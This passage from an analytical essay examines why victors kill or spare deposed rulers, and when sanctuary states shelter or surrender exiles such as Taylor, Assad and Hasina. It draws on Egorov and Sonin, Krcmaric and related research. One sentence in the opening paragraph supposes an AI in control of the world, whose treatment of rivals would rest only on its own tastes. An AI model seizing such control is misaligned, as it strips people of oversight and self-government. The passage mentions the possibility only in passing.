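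The bottom rows also show that a ruler who almost never loses has little at stake in the choice, because a spared rival will almost certainly fail and no later victor is likely to punish a killing. Killing is better by 1.6 when the ruler wins 90 percent of his fights, by 0.6 at 99 percent and by 0.07 at 99.9 percent. At that point a moral cost of 0.1 is enough to make him spare his rival, so near the top of the scale such a cost can reverse the trend in the table and make stronger rulers more merciful. A small taste for revenge would have the opposite effect. A winner who can never lose, as might one day be true of an AI in control of the world, has no strategic reason to kill or to spare, so the choice depends only on his own moral costs and tastes.

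### Venezuela's returning generals

Venezuela from 1830 to 1964 is an example of mercy toward defeated rivals. By one count, it had 56 changes of leader in that period, including 14 returns to office by ten former leaders. General José Antonio Páez was president twice before he rebelled against President José Tadeo Monagas and went into exile. Monagas fell in 1858, took refuge in the French embassy and retired to France. Páez returned and ruled as dictator from 1861 to 1863. Monagas returned to power in 1868.

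No victor in this period executed a ruler he had overthrown. Egorov and Sonin note that Joaquín Crespo, a former president, died in 1898 while fighting a revolt against the successor he had chosen, and that Monagas's brother, also a former president, died in jail after the coup of 1858. They leave out Carlos Delgado Chalbaud, whom kidnappers murdered in 1950, but he was still head of the ruling junta when he died.

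One explanation is that Venezuela had no royal family or aristocracy to limit the number of contenders, so killing one rival left many others. Rulers also expected to lose office soon, so they treated their predecessors leniently. This leniency did not extend to the people who fought for these men. The civil war that followed Monagas's fall killed at least tens of thousands of Venezuelans.

Mexico, another cited example, fits the model less well. Of its 54 presidents and provisional rulers in the nineteenth century, 17 held office more than once, and General Antonio López de Santa Anna came back at least five times. But Mexican governments also shot former rulers, including President Vicente Guerrero in 1831 and Emperor Maximilian in 1867. Anastasio Bustamante, whose government shot Guerrero, lost power in 1832, went into exile and returned as president in 1837. His survival fits the model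 only if Mexican victors were willing to overlook at least one killing.

### The Ottoman sultans

In a hereditary monarchy the contenders are the ruler's brothers, sons and nephews. There are only so many of them, so killing them can buy a long quiet. The survey by Egorov and Sonin adds that a defeated prince cannot save himself by renouncing his claim, because it comes from his birth. (Some founders of Chinese dynasties nevertheless pensioned off the sovereigns they displaced.)

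The Ottoman dynasty, which ruled from 1281 to 1922, is their main example. Mehmed III had all his brothers killed when he took the throne in 1595, sixteen by the authors' count and nineteen by the more usual one. In 1808, as rebels approached to restore his deposed cousin Selim III, Mustafa IV ordered the deaths of Selim and his brother Mahmud, which together would have left Mustafa the last male of the dynasty. Selim died, but Mahmud escaped, took the throne and had Mustafa killed within months, which is consistent with the talion law.

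By one count, 16 of the 36 Ottoman sultans abdicated or lost the throne to a rival, and 11 of those 16 died by violence during or soon after their fall. The figure of 11 looks too high. Mehmed IV lost the throne in 1687 and Ahmed III in 1730, and both lived for more than five years afterwards, confined to palaces.

The larger problem with the example is that the Ottoman treatment of rivals changed while succession remained hereditary. Ahmed I spared his brother Mustafa in 1603, and later sultans mostly locked up their male relatives instead of routinely killing them.

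Other hereditary monarchies differed from the Ottoman one too, as Egorov and Sonin acknowledge. Russia's rulers lasted about as long on average as the sultans, but seldom killed the relatives they displaced. In England, victors hardly ever killed defeated opponents of high birth in cold blood between the eleventh and early fourteenth centuries, but did so repeatedly during the Wars of the Roses, from 1455 to 1485. Egorov and Sonin take such contrasts as evidence that the same institutions can support either pattern. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since it is consistent with both sparing and killing rivals in the same kingdom.

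If victors consider whether a defeated ruler killed his own predecessor, killings should cluster. Egorov and Sonin list six countries where victors killed at least two fallen leaders within about fifty years: Afghanistan, Bangladesh, the Comoros, Iraq, Liberia and Nigeria. Some of these sequences fit the theory closely. Abdul Karim Qasim led the Iraqi coup of 1958 in which soldiers killed King Faisal II, and the plotters who overthrew Qasim in 1963 shot him. But a violent period in a country's history would produce such clusters even if victors ignored those records. A proper test would compare the fates of rulers who had killed their predecessors with the fates of those who had not, in similar circumstances. Egorov and Sonin chose their cases to illustrate the theory and did not run that test.

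### What the model leaves out

The 2005 model has no natural deaths, so if winners spare each other, the same two people alternate in office forever. Once a winner kills his rival, at least one of the two contenders always has a record of killing, because anyone who later kills the killer acquires one too.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* (Egorov and Sonin 2023) adds a fixed chance that either rival dies in any period and replaces killing with repression, which also covers imprisonment. The equilibrium in which everyone represses still exists. Restraint is again possible under a wider range of conditions when repression does the victim great harm and new challengers are likely. But a chain of repression can now end, because a ruler who has repressed rivals may die naturally and leave the contest to newcomers who have not. A victor may even spare a dangerous enemy if the enemy is likely to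 die soon.

The 2023 paper also considers the ruler's advisers. A ruler with a record of repression has more to lose from defeat, so he prefers loyal advisers to competent ones, who can better judge when they would gain by betraying him. Poor advice then leads him to make mistakes that may end his rule.

The assumption of a single challenger at a time probably makes mercy look safer than it is, because a spared rival takes the only challenger's place and keeps newcomers out. Real rulers who spare one rival still have to deal with others. On the other hand, the model leaves out any option between killing a rival and setting him free to fight again. Exile and prison reduce the danger without a killing, though they may not remove it. Empress Elizabeth of Russia took the throne from the infant Ivan VI in 1741 and imprisoned him. He survived her, but in 1764, under Catherine the Great, his guards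 killed him when an officer tried to set him free.

Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, found evidence that leaders who purged their rivals after surviving a coup attempt stayed in power longer than those who did not. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of purging, because a ruler needs to be fairly secure to carry out a purge.

The political scientist Alexandre Debs has a different explanation for why victors kill. In his model (Debs 2010), a leader and several factions first settle whether he stays in office and, if not, whether he survives. The survivors then divide a prize. The factions may kill a fallen leader because he cannot credibly promise not to use violence against them later, and the greater his capacity for violence, the more likely they are to kill him. How he treated his own predecessors does not matter in this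 model.

In Debs's model, a general who has never killed a rival is in danger because he is a general, while in Egorov and Sonin's his clean record can protect him. Venezuela fits Egorov and Sonin's model better, since most of its fallen rulers were generals and several came back by force, yet their successors did not execute them. One country cannot settle the matter, and Debs claims only that generals run a higher risk than others.

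Debs argues in *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?* (2016) that a fallen military dictator is less of a threat to an elected government than to another dictator, because skill in violence counts for less where elections decide who governs. Military dictators should therefore expect milder treatment under democracy, and their regimes should democratize more quickly.

Elections may have protected Ceaușescu's successor in a similar way. Ion Iliescu led the government that had the Ceaușescus shot, and under the talion law he should have feared for his life when he lost office. He lost the 1996 election, regained the presidency in 2000 and died in 2025, aged 95.

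## Why do sanctuary states take in deposed rulers, and do they keep them?

Exile puts a deposed ruler out of his successors' reach, but his safety then depends on the host's promise, which no court will enforce either. The host usually has less reason than his successors to want him dead or in jail, but its promise has to last for the rest of his life. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that the host gives him up, he has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty. In the earlier worked example, a ruler with a 40 percent chance of holding on would leave only if he thought the promise had at least a 55 percent chance of being kept. He should therefore accept this host's offer if he expects to live ten more years and refuse it if he expects to live twenty. This comparison is a little too harsh on exile because it ignores the years he lives safely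 before the host gives him up.

### What a host gains and what it pays

Some hosts feel indebted to an old ally, and some want to end a neighbour's war. Others want to use the exiled ruler for their own ends. Julius Nyerere of Tanzania sheltered Milton Obote, whom Idi Amin had overthrown as president of Uganda in 1971, and in 1972 let Obote's followers invade Uganda from Tanzania. The invasion failed, but Tanzania's army drove Amin out in 1979, and Obote regained the presidency in 1980.

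A host may also shelter a deposed ruler to reassure others still in office. Teodoro Obiang, the president of Equatorial Guinea, said in 2018 that he would protect Yahya Jammeh, the former ruler of Gambia, partly so that other African leaders would not be afraid to give up power. Obiang had ruled since 1979 and had a personal interest in such protection.

Taking in a deposed ruler can do the host state great harm. In October 1979 the United States admitted the deposed Shah of Iran for cancer treatment. Two weeks later Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and demanded that he be sent home to stand trial. Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days. The Shah moved on to Panama, left for Egypt as Iran was preparing an extradition request, and died in Cairo in July 1980.

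The International Criminal Court (ICC) is the permanent court in The Hague for war crimes and similar offences. Michael Gilligan's 2006 model of the court assumes that a host loses nothing by sheltering a wanted ruler. Krcmaric objects that other states, above all powerful Western democracies, can penalize the host, and that rulers who foresee this will trust an offer of exile less.

A host gets some of the benefits of sheltering a deposed ruler at once, while the harms continue. Suppose that ending a neighbour's war is worth 10 to the host, that keeping its word is worth 1 a year in reputation, and that foreign pressure does it 3 a year in harm. The host has good reason to take the ruler in, since after three years it would still be 4 ahead. But once he has left his country and the war is over, each further year of sheltering him leaves the host 2 worse off, so it does better to give him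 up. A ruler choosing a host should therefore consider what it will still gain from him in ten years.

### Where rulers go

In *Dictators in Exile* (2017), Abel Escribà-Folch and Daniel Krcmaric studied where autocrats have fled since the Second World War, comparing the country each man went to with the others he might have gone to. Fleeing dictators tended to choose states that were nearby, militarily powerful, and tied to their own country by alliance, trade or colonial history. They also favoured states that had sheltered other dictators and tended to avoid democracies.

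A strong host can ignore pressure that would force a weak one to give up a deposed ruler, and a host with a record of sheltering dictators has shown that its promises of protection can be trusted. But where dictators go may depend as much on which hosts will accept them as on which they prefer. Democracies may refuse them more often than other states do, as France refused Ben Ali.

During the Cold War some deposed rulers found shelter in democracies. In February 1986 the United States flew Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to France and Marcos to Hawaii. American prosecutors indicted Marcos in 1988 over money they said he had stolen, and he died in Honolulu the next year before he could stand trial. France had agreed to take Duvalier for only a few days and refused him asylum, but no other country wanted him, and he stayed for almost 25 years. He went home voluntarily in 2011, faced charges there,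 and died in 2014 without a verdict. Amin fled to Libya and then settled in Saudi Arabia, which supported him on condition that he stayed out of politics. In 1989 he travelled to Zaire on a false passport, apparently hoping to return to Uganda. Zaire sent him back to Saudi Arabia, which took him in again, and he died in Jeddah on 16 August 2003.

### Charles Taylor in Nigeria

Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia and flew to Nigeria five days before Amin's death. He had started a civil war in 1989 and won an election in 1997. He had also armed a rebel movement in neighbouring Sierra Leone that was notorious for cutting off people's hands. In March 2003 the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which Sierra Leone and the United Nations had set up, secretly indicted him for his part in those crimes. Its prosecutor made the indictment public on 4 June, when Taylor was in Ghana for the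 opening of peace talks, but Ghana let him fly home.

By July rebels were shelling Monrovia, the capital, and President George W. Bush was calling on Taylor to leave. Nigeria had a strong interest in his departure. Its soldiers had spent much of the 1990s trying to keep peace in Liberia, and its government was about to send them back. President Olusegun Obasanjo offered asylum on condition that Taylor stayed out of Liberian politics. Other African leaders supported the plan, and the presidents of South Africa, Ghana and Mozambique attended the handover in Monrovia on 11 August. A week later the government, the rebels and the political parties signed a peace agreement.

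Obasanjo publicly insisted that nobody would harass Nigeria into giving Taylor up, but he also said he would hand Taylor over if an elected government of Liberia asked for him. The guarantee therefore depended on Taylor's successors and was secure only until Liberia held an election.

Pressure on Obasanjo began almost at once. In November 2003 the US Congress set aside a $2 million reward for Taylor's capture. The European Parliament and both houses of Congress called for his surrender in 2005. The Special Court's prosecutor alleged that Taylor was still meddling in the region from his villa in Calabar and had been behind an attempt to kill the president of Guinea, which would have broken the terms of his asylum. Nigeria replied that it had seen no proof. Meanwhile, UN peacekeepers had disarmed the Liberian factions, so surrendering Taylor no longer carried much risk of restarting the war.

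Ellen Johnson Sirleaf became Liberia's elected president in January 2006. She had other priorities and feared what Taylor's supporters might do, but American officials pressed her, and in March she asked Nigeria to hand him over. On 25 March Obasanjo announced that Liberia could take him. Nigeria did not arrest him, and two days later he disappeared from his villa in Calabar. Obasanjo was due to meet Bush at the White House on 29 March, and the Americans hinted that the meeting might not take place. Early that morning Nigerian border guards caught Taylor near the frontier with Cameroon, hundreds of miles from Calabar, and the meeting went ahead. Nigeria flew him to Monrovia, where UN peacekeepers arrested him and took him to Sierra Leone the same day.

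The Special Court for Sierra Leone moved Charles Taylor's trial to The Hague because it feared unrest. In April 2012 it convicted him of planning and aiding murder, rape, the use of child soldiers and other crimes in Sierra Leone, and in May it sentenced him to 50 years. He lost his appeal in 2013 and went to a British prison.

Taylor's exile lasted two years and seven months. Whether Nigeria broke its word is debatable, since Obasanjo had stated his condition early on. But the other presidents at the handover had at least encouraged Taylor to think he would be safe if he left.

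### Assad in Russia

Russia has so far been a more reliable host for Bashar al-Assad, who flew there on 8 December 2024, the day rebels took Damascus. On 11 August 2026 a criminal court in Damascus sentenced him to death in his absence. It was his first conviction, according to Reuters' *Syria sentences absent Bashar al-Assad to death over killings, torture* (2026). Xinhua's *Syrian court sentences former President Bashar al-Assad to death in absentia* (2026) adds that the judges were unanimous and condemned nine former officials in all. One was Assad's cousin Atef Najib, who ran political security in Daraa when the 2011 protests began there. Najib had stayed in Syria, where the new authorities arrested him in January 2025.

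Russia has continued to shelter Assad since the verdict. Karpenko (2026), in *Захарова рассказала, почему Башара Асада приняли в России*, reports that when a journalist asked on 27 August whether Moscow might hand him over, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, answered that it had taken him in on purely humanitarian grounds. On 14 October the deputy foreign minister, Georgy Borisenko, was more explicit, saying that the decision to grant Assad asylum was final, even as relations between Moscow and Damascus improved, according to Lusa's *Rússia reitera recusa em entregar à Síria presidente deposto Bashar al-Assad* (2026). Noude (2026), in *La Russie ne va pas livrer Bachar al-Assad à la Syrie*, adds that in the same interview Borisenko repeated that Russia had acted on humanitarian grounds and said that Syria's new rulers understood it would not change its position.

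Assad's government signed an extradition treaty with Russia in June 2022. The treaty lets either country refuse to surrender someone who faces the death penalty, so the Damascus court gave Russia a legal ground for refusing by sentencing Assad to death. Russia would probably have refused anyway. Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, reportedly raised Assad's surrender with Vladimir Putin in 2025, without success.

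Perry (2026), in *Bashar Assad's lonely Moscow exile*, describes Assad living under guard between a penthouse and a villa while Russia courts the government that overthrew him, and judges that Putin has little use for him. Sheltering Assad could put Russia's interests in Syria at risk, including its military bases, which the two countries agreed in August to turn into joint training and logistics centres. But Syria signed that agreement in the same month as the death sentence, which suggests that its new rulers would not give up much to get him back. Russia most likely keeps him to maintain its reputation for protecting allies, although its officials are unlikely to say so. It also shelters Viktor Yanukovych, who fled there from Ukraine in 2014, and Putin has other allies who may one day need refuge.

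### Hasina in India and Jammeh in Equatorial Guinea

Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, fled to India, her closest foreign ally, in August 2024 after weeks of protests in which her security forces killed hundreds of people. A Bangladeshi tribunal sentenced her to death in her absence in November 2025, and Bangladesh has repeatedly asked India to extradite her.

India's foreign ministry said on 25 November 2026 that it was still examining the request to extradite Sheikh Hasina and that a voluntary return on a travel document would be a separate matter, according to IANS's *Sheikh Hasina's voluntary return to Bangladesh separate from extradition request* (2026). Hasina reportedly wants to fly home on 16 December, the anniversary of Bangladesh's victory in its war of independence. A Bangladeshi minister answered that she would come back in handcuffs.

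Earlier that month, BBC Bangla had reported that India wanted a fresh trial for Sheikh Hasina and a chance for her to appeal against the death sentence. Bangladesh denied any such talks, according to The New Indian Express' *'No such talks': Bangladesh denies India set conditions for Sheikh Hasina's extradition* (2026). If India did ask, it may have wanted terms that would let it hand her over without seeming to abandon an ally. Reviewing the extradition request indefinitely also lets India keep its promise to her, avoid a formal refusal, and retain something to trade with Bangladesh.

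Yahya Jammeh left with more written assurances than any of the others. He had ruled Gambia for 22 years when he lost the election of December 2016. He conceded, changed his mind a week later, and gave up power in January 2017 only after West African troops had crossed the border. On the day he left, the regional bloc ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations issued a joint declaration. They promised to work with Gambia's new government to protect his safety, dignity and lawful property, and said he was free to come home when he chose. They also promised to ensure that states that took him in did not face harassment or sanctions for it, in an attempt to reduce the risks of hosting him.

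The declaration did not grant Jammeh an amnesty, and the new government did not consider itself bound to leave him alone. In 2021 a Gambian truth commission recommended that he stand trial for murder, torture and rape, and the government accepted the recommendation in 2022. In December 2024 ECOWAS, one of the three bodies behind the declaration, approved a special tribunal to try crimes committed under his rule. Equatorial Guinea had still not handed him over. By then the declaration gave him little protection, and he was relying almost entirely on Obiang, who was 82.

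### Which hosts have held firm

Two older exiles ended differently. Mengistu Haile Mariam, the military ruler of Ethiopia, fled to Zimbabwe in 1991. An Ethiopian court sentenced him to death in his absence in 2008, but Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, refused to surrender him. Hissène Habré of Chad had reached Senegal a few months before Mengistu fled and lived there undisturbed for most of the next two decades. Belgium, where some of his victims had brought a case, requested his extradition in 2005. The International Court of Justice ruled in July 2012 that Senegal must try or extradite him, and a special court in Senegal sentenced him to life in prison in 2016.

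| Ruler | Host | Who sought him or her | What the host did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habré | Senegal, from 1990 | Victims, Belgium | Arrested him in 2013 and tried him |
| Mengistu | Zimbabwe, from 1991 | Ethiopia | Kept him |
| Taylor | Nigeria, from 2003 | Special Court, United States, Liberia | Surrendered him in 2006 |
| Jammeh | Equatorial Guinea, from 2017 | Victims, Gambia | Still had him in December 2024 |
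| Hasina | India, from 2024 | Bangladesh | Still examining the request in November 2026 |
| Assad | Russia, from 2024 | Syria | Reaffirmed his asylum in October 2026 |

Sanctuary states have seldom given up a deposed ruler just because his home country demanded it. Ethiopia had little leverage over Zimbabwe, which sheltered Mengistu, and Syria, which wants Assad back, needs Russia's goodwill at least as much as Russia needs Syria's. Nigeria gave up Charles Taylor when the United States, whose favour President Obasanjo wanted, took up the case. In Senegal, the pressure to act against Hissène Habré came from foreign courts and from victims who had campaigned for years.

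A change of ruler in the host state can also end an exile's protection. Senegal moved against Habré after Macky Sall defeated President Abdoulaye Wade in the 2012 election. But Mengistu kept his protection after the army forced Mugabe out in 2017, and Nigeria surrendered Taylor under the same president who had invited him.

Both hosts that gave up their guests had elected governments, while voters could not easily remove the governments of Zimbabwe, Equatorial Guinea and Russia, which kept theirs. This fits the tendency of fleeing dictators to avoid democracies. India, a democracy, is the exception, so its decision on Hasina will be informative. However, all six cases are famous, and many obscure exiles have probably lived out their lives without anyone asking for their return. A count of all exiled rulers would make hosts look more reliable than this table does.

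### What an exile can do to the country he left

A host that keeps its promise may protect a deposed ruler who goes on fighting. Hasina has addressed her supporters online from India, and in February 2025 a speech she was due to give set off a riot in which crowds tore down her father's house in Dhaka. Rebels drove François Bozizé out of the Central African Republic in 2013. He returned in 2019, and the following year armed groups allied with him marched on the capital. The most famous case is Napoleon's escape from Elba.

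In *I'll Be Back?*, Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch examined whether such cases are typical. They first compared countries over time, using their own data on leaders in exile, and found that having a former ruler abroad was associated with more civil conflict, coups and protest. The difficulty is that a ruler usually goes into exile because his country is already in turmoil, which could easily continue whether he lives or dies.

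Their other test partly addresses this problem by comparing countries whose leaders escaped into exile with countries whose leaders were killed. In both groups the ruler's fall was typically violent, and luck sometimes decided whether he got away. Soldiers caught Ceaușescu as he was fleeing, for example. Exile was again associated with more instability. But rulers who escape may differ from those who do not. A ruler with a plane, loyal officers and a foreign ally is more likely to get out, and those officers and that ally could make trouble for his successors even without him.

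The result fits the finding by Kubota and colleagues that more than half of exiled leaders eventually went home, and it helps to explain why some victors prefer to kill deposed rulers. It is less useful to a mediator deciding whether to offer exile, because the alternative is usually a ruler who stays and fights, and a troublesome exile may still be better for the country than another year of war. These comparisons also group all hosts together. Saudi Arabia kept Amin quiet for most of his exile, whereas Tanzania armed Obote, and that difference probably matters more to the country left behind than exile itself.

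### Rebel leaders

Leaders who never held office also flee. In *The Narrowing Path*, Kim traced 434 leaders of 238 rebel groups and found that 93 of them, or 21 percent, went into exile at least once after their war had begun. They went disproportionately to countries that had sponsored their group, shared an official language with their own country, or had colonial ties to it.

Rebels have more to fear at home than rulers do. A government can offer a rebel leader an amnesty, but international law increasingly restricts amnesties for war crimes and other atrocities. Kim reasoned that rebels accused of such crimes would flee more often when their own state was committed to punishing those crimes. The study calls a rebel leader "culpable" if Amnesty International had accused the leader's group of abuses, which is a broader definition than in the research on rulers. It covers 56 percent of the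 rebel leaders. Where domestic law required punishment for war crimes, these leaders were about 1 percent more likely to leave in a given year, and where the ICC was heavily involved, about 1.5 percent. Kim found no such effect for leaders whose groups had not been accused. These figures seem to be percentage points, and if so the effects are large, because fewer than one leader in a hundred left in a typical year.

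Many states have laws that let their courts try war crimes committed anywhere in the world, a principle called universal jurisdiction. European courts began to use it seriously around 1998, the year of Pinochet's arrest in London. Kim also found that after that year, accused rebel leaders were less likely to flee to states with such laws, while leaders with clean records were more likely to. Rebels whose groups had killed more than 50 civilians in a year also avoided members of the ICC, which must carry out the court's arrest warrants. Belgium, a member, arrested the Congolese rebel leader Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2008 and sent him to The Hague, where appeal judges acquitted him ten years later.

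The evidence on destinations is thin. Kim paired each move with up to 187 countries the leader might have chosen, so the 1,665 pairs behind the ICC result represent only about nine actual moves. The estimated effect would cut the odds of choosing an ICC member by a factor of several million, and an estimate that large usually means that no leader in the group made such a move. The effect is no longer statistically significant under the broader definition of culpability. Its direction is still plausible and is consistent with the rulers' cases, since Russia, India and Equatorial Guinea are all outside the ICC.

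A host can also detain its guest rather than surrender him or let him go. Rwanda had backed Laurent Nkunda, who led a rebellion in eastern Congo. He fled there in January 2009 after his talks with the Congolese government collapsed, and Rwanda detained him under international pressure. He was still under house arrest when Kim wrote, some fifteen years later.

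## Does the threat of prosecution make rulers cling to power?

A state sheltering a deposed ruler seldom comes under strong pressure to surrender him unless a court wants to try him. Until the late 1990s, that court was nearly always in his own country. Since then, foreign and international courts have also pursued former rulers. Several political scientists argue that brutal rulers have responded by holding on to power longer and fighting harder. Others reply that these courts make rulers less brutal in the first place.

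### The arrest of Pinochet

On 16 October 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former ruler, in a London clinic. A Spanish judge wanted to try him for torture and killings under his rule. Chile's amnesty did not bind a Spanish court, and in March 1999 Britain's highest court decided that a former head of state could be extradited for torture. The British government let Pinochet go home a year later because it judged him too ill to stand trial.

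Before Augusto Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998, no state had arrested a foreign ex-ruler for international crimes, which include genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Krcmaric therefore treats the arrest as a shock to other rulers' beliefs about whether exile was safe. Rulers watch what happens to their peers, so those responsible for atrocities now had to consider that a host country might give them up, while other rulers had little new to fear. Krcmaric expected exile to become rarer among culpable leaders, meaning those whose states had carried out mass killings of civilians while they were in power, and to stay about as common among other leaders.

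### How he tested the idea

Krcmaric's data have one row for each leader in each year, showing whether the leader went into exile that year. He took the leaders and their fates up to 2004 from the Archigos dataset and coded 2005 to 2010 himself by the same rules. He counts a leader as culpable if state agents deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group in a sustained campaign. The label applies from the year the killing starts until the leader leaves office. Ahmed Sékou Touré ruled Guinea from 1958 to 1984 and the killing began in 1960, so he counts as culpable in all but his first two years.

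Krcmaric then fitted the same statistical model separately to the years before 1998 and the years from 1998 on. The model controls for the intensity of any armed conflict, attempts at revolution, whether the country was a democracy, and how closely it voted with the West at the United Nations. A second model, for civil wars, estimates how quickly fighting ends between a government and a single rebel group.

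The table gives his 2014 results as ratios, where 1 means culpable leaders did not differ from others. The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from his coefficients and standard errors.

| Culpable leaders compared with others | 1960–1997 | 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of going into exile in a given year | 0.93 (0.55–1.57) | 0.12 (0.02–0.65) |
| Rate at which their civil wars end | 0.79 (0.57–1.11) | 0.52 (0.31–0.87) |
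| Leader-years in the exile model | 5,257 | 2,224 |
| Government–rebel pairs in the war model | 268 | 94 |

Before 1998, culpable leaders went into exile about as often as others. Afterwards they were about six times less likely to do so, according to *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018). The figure in the 2014 draft was about seven. Their civil wars ended at about half the rate of other leaders'. *The Justice Dilemma* (Krcmaric 2020) extends the argument to book length and adds studies of Charles Taylor, Muammar Gaddafi and Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso.

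### How much the test can bear

The fit of the 2014 model implies only roughly twenty exiles in the thirteen years of the later period. The wide margin of error around the main result suggests that only one or two of these, presumably including Taylor's flight to Nigeria, involved culpable leaders. If so, one or two more such escapes would have roughly halved the estimated gap.

In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, a 2018 summary of the research, Krcmaric named Assad among the brutal rulers who preferred clinging to power to retiring abroad. Assad held on for six more years and then fled to Moscow. Sheikh Hasina had left for India four months earlier. She may also count as culpable, since the UN estimates that up to 1,400 people died in that summer's protests. Both still went into exile, though to states outside the ICC, as Krcmaric's theory would suggest.

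Other things also changed around 1998. The superpowers' habit of rescuing their clients, as the United States had rescued Marcos, had ended with the Cold War a few years before. Krcmaric therefore repeated the early analysis on 1989 to 1997 alone and again found no difference between culpable leaders and others. That helps, but those nine years contain few exiles, and a small sample often misses a real difference. In July 1998, three months before the arrest, governments also adopted the treaty that created the ICC. Yearly data cannot separate the effects of the two events, and Krcmaric's 2018 summary treats both as part of the same turning point.

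He also used a statistical procedure to estimate the date at which exile among culpable leaders changed most, and the result was 1997, the last year before the arrest. The procedure, devised by the economists Zivot and Andrews, tests whether a series drifts like a random walk and estimates a break date in the process, so its highly significant result does not establish that the break is real.

The evidence on civil wars is weaker than the evidence on exile. Before 1998, wars under culpable leaders already seemed to end somewhat more slowly than wars under other leaders, though the difference was not statistically significant. The gap then widened, but chance could easily produce a change that large (p is about 0.18, if the two periods are independent). The same calculation for exile gives a p of about 0.02.

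The threat of prosecution may change which rulers count as culpable. If it deters massacres, as Krcmaric also argues, the rulers who carry them out anyway are an unusual group. They may care less about retirement or be surer of winning, and such rulers would rarely flee under any legal regime. The better deterrence works, the more serious this problem becomes. Krcmaric checked for it with a model that estimates the decisions to kill and to flee together, and found no significant link between the unmeasured causes of each. With so few exiles, the check could easily have missed one.

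It is also not obvious that the arrests of these years taught rulers to avoid exile. Pinochet lived safely in Chile and was arrested only when he travelled abroad. Of the five other leaders whose arrests Krcmaric says reinforced the lesson, only Taylor and Hissène Habré had taken refuge abroad. Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia, Khieu Samphan of Cambodia and Gbagbo were in their own countries. A ruler following the news could reasonably have concluded that leaving office was dangerous wherever he went, but that exile in a country such as Saudi Arabia was still safer than staying at home.

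### Gaddafi and Ben Ali

In 2011 the rulers of neighbouring Tunisia and Libya faced uprisings within weeks of each other. Ben Ali of Tunisia flew to Saudi Arabia on 14 January, after four weeks of protest. Gaddafi fought until rebels captured and killed him on 20 October. Krcmaric offers the two cases as tentative support for his theory. Ben Ali had not used overwhelming force, so he could expect little pressure on his host. Gaddafi faced an ICC warrant and Western demands for his trial, which no host could credibly promise to resist.

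Justice in Conflict's *Before you go Supporting Exile for Gaddafi, Beware of What You Assume* reports that some states that had strongly supported referring Libya to the ICC were looking for a refuge for Gaddafi. Uganda, an early supporter of the court, said it would welcome him, though as an ICC member it would have had a duty to arrest him. Such an offer gave little reassurance to Gaddafi, who had helped to arm Taylor and had followed his career closely.

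The dates fit less well. Gaddafi vowed on television on 22 February to die in Libya as a martyr. The UN Security Council referred Libya to the ICC four days later, and the court issued its warrant on 27 June. He could have foreseen the referral, and Krcmaric's theory requires only that he feared prosecution in general. Still, the warrant cannot have caused a decision he had announced four months earlier, though it may have stopped him from changing his mind once the war turned against him.

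Ben Ali and Gaddafi also differed in their means of fighting. Tunisia's army was small and stood apart from the regime, and it would not save Ben Ali. Gaddafi had brigades under his sons' command and a great deal of oil money. In the earlier algebra, his chance of holding on was much higher, which was reason enough to fight. And Ben Ali may not have chosen exile. He later said through his lawyer that he had meant only to see his family safely to Jeddah and that the plane had left without him. The claim is self-serving, but if it is true, his exile is not an example of a ruler leaving because he trusted his host.

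### When a cell in The Hague is better than the alternative

Contrary to Krcmaric, Gilligan's model of the ICC concludes that the court will not prolong any dictator's reign. The earlier worked example, in which office is worth 10 to a ruler, a safe exit 2 and punishment at home −20, helps explain why. Suppose that a cell in The Hague, where nobody is executed, is worth −6.

A ruler with a 40 percent chance of holding on has an expected payoff of −8 from fighting. He would rather surrender to the court, so other states can refuse him asylum and he will still leave. A ruler with a 50 percent chance has an expected payoff of −5 from fighting and will not surrender. Other states still want him gone, so they offer him asylum and he takes it. Neither stays longer than he would have without the court, but the weaker one goes to prison instead of into exile. Rulers who foresee this have a little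 more reason to avoid atrocities.

Krcmaric objects that no head of state had ever surrendered voluntarily to an international tribunal. Hashim Thaçi has since come close, resigning as president of Kosovo in November 2020 and going to The Hague to face charges, although he was not escaping execution at home. Krcmaric's other objection, that hosts do suffer for sheltering wanted men, matters more. If the host keeps the ruler with probability s, exile is worth 2s − 6(1 − s), and the ruler leaves when that is more than fighting is worth.

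| Chance of holding on | Value of fighting | How reliable the host must be |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −8 | Any host will do |
| 50% | −5 | 12.5% |
| 60% | −2 | 50% |
| 70% | 1 | 87.5% |

So an unreliable host keeps strong rulers in place, but a ruler who is likely to lose should go into exile even if his host will probably betray him. This is a problem for the claim that international justice makes rulers fight on when they have little chance of winning. The claim works only if the ruler dreads a foreign prison about as much as death at home, or if, without international prosecution, he could have expected to be left alone at home.

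In *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, Prorok (2017) studied every pairing of a government and a rebel group in civil wars from 2002 to 2013. Where leaders faced relatively little danger of punishment at home, active involvement by the ICC made a war significantly less likely to end. This effect shrank as the danger at home rose, because a leader who expects to be killed by his enemies has little more to fear from prosecution.

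In northern Uganda, the threat of prosecution may have discouraged a rebel leader from making peace. Uganda had offered rebels an amnesty since 2000, so Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army, could have returned home without being prosecuted there. The International Criminal Court made its warrants for him and other commanders public in October 2005. In the peace talks that began the next year, he wanted the warrants lifted, and in 2008 he failed to sign the final agreement. Some observers nevertheless credit the warrants with pushing him to negotiate.

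Prorok corrected for the ICC's non-random choice of cases, but any such correction rests on little data. By the end of 2013 the court had opened investigations in only eight countries, all in Africa, and it tends to step in where a war is already intractable.

### Oppositions with blood on their hands

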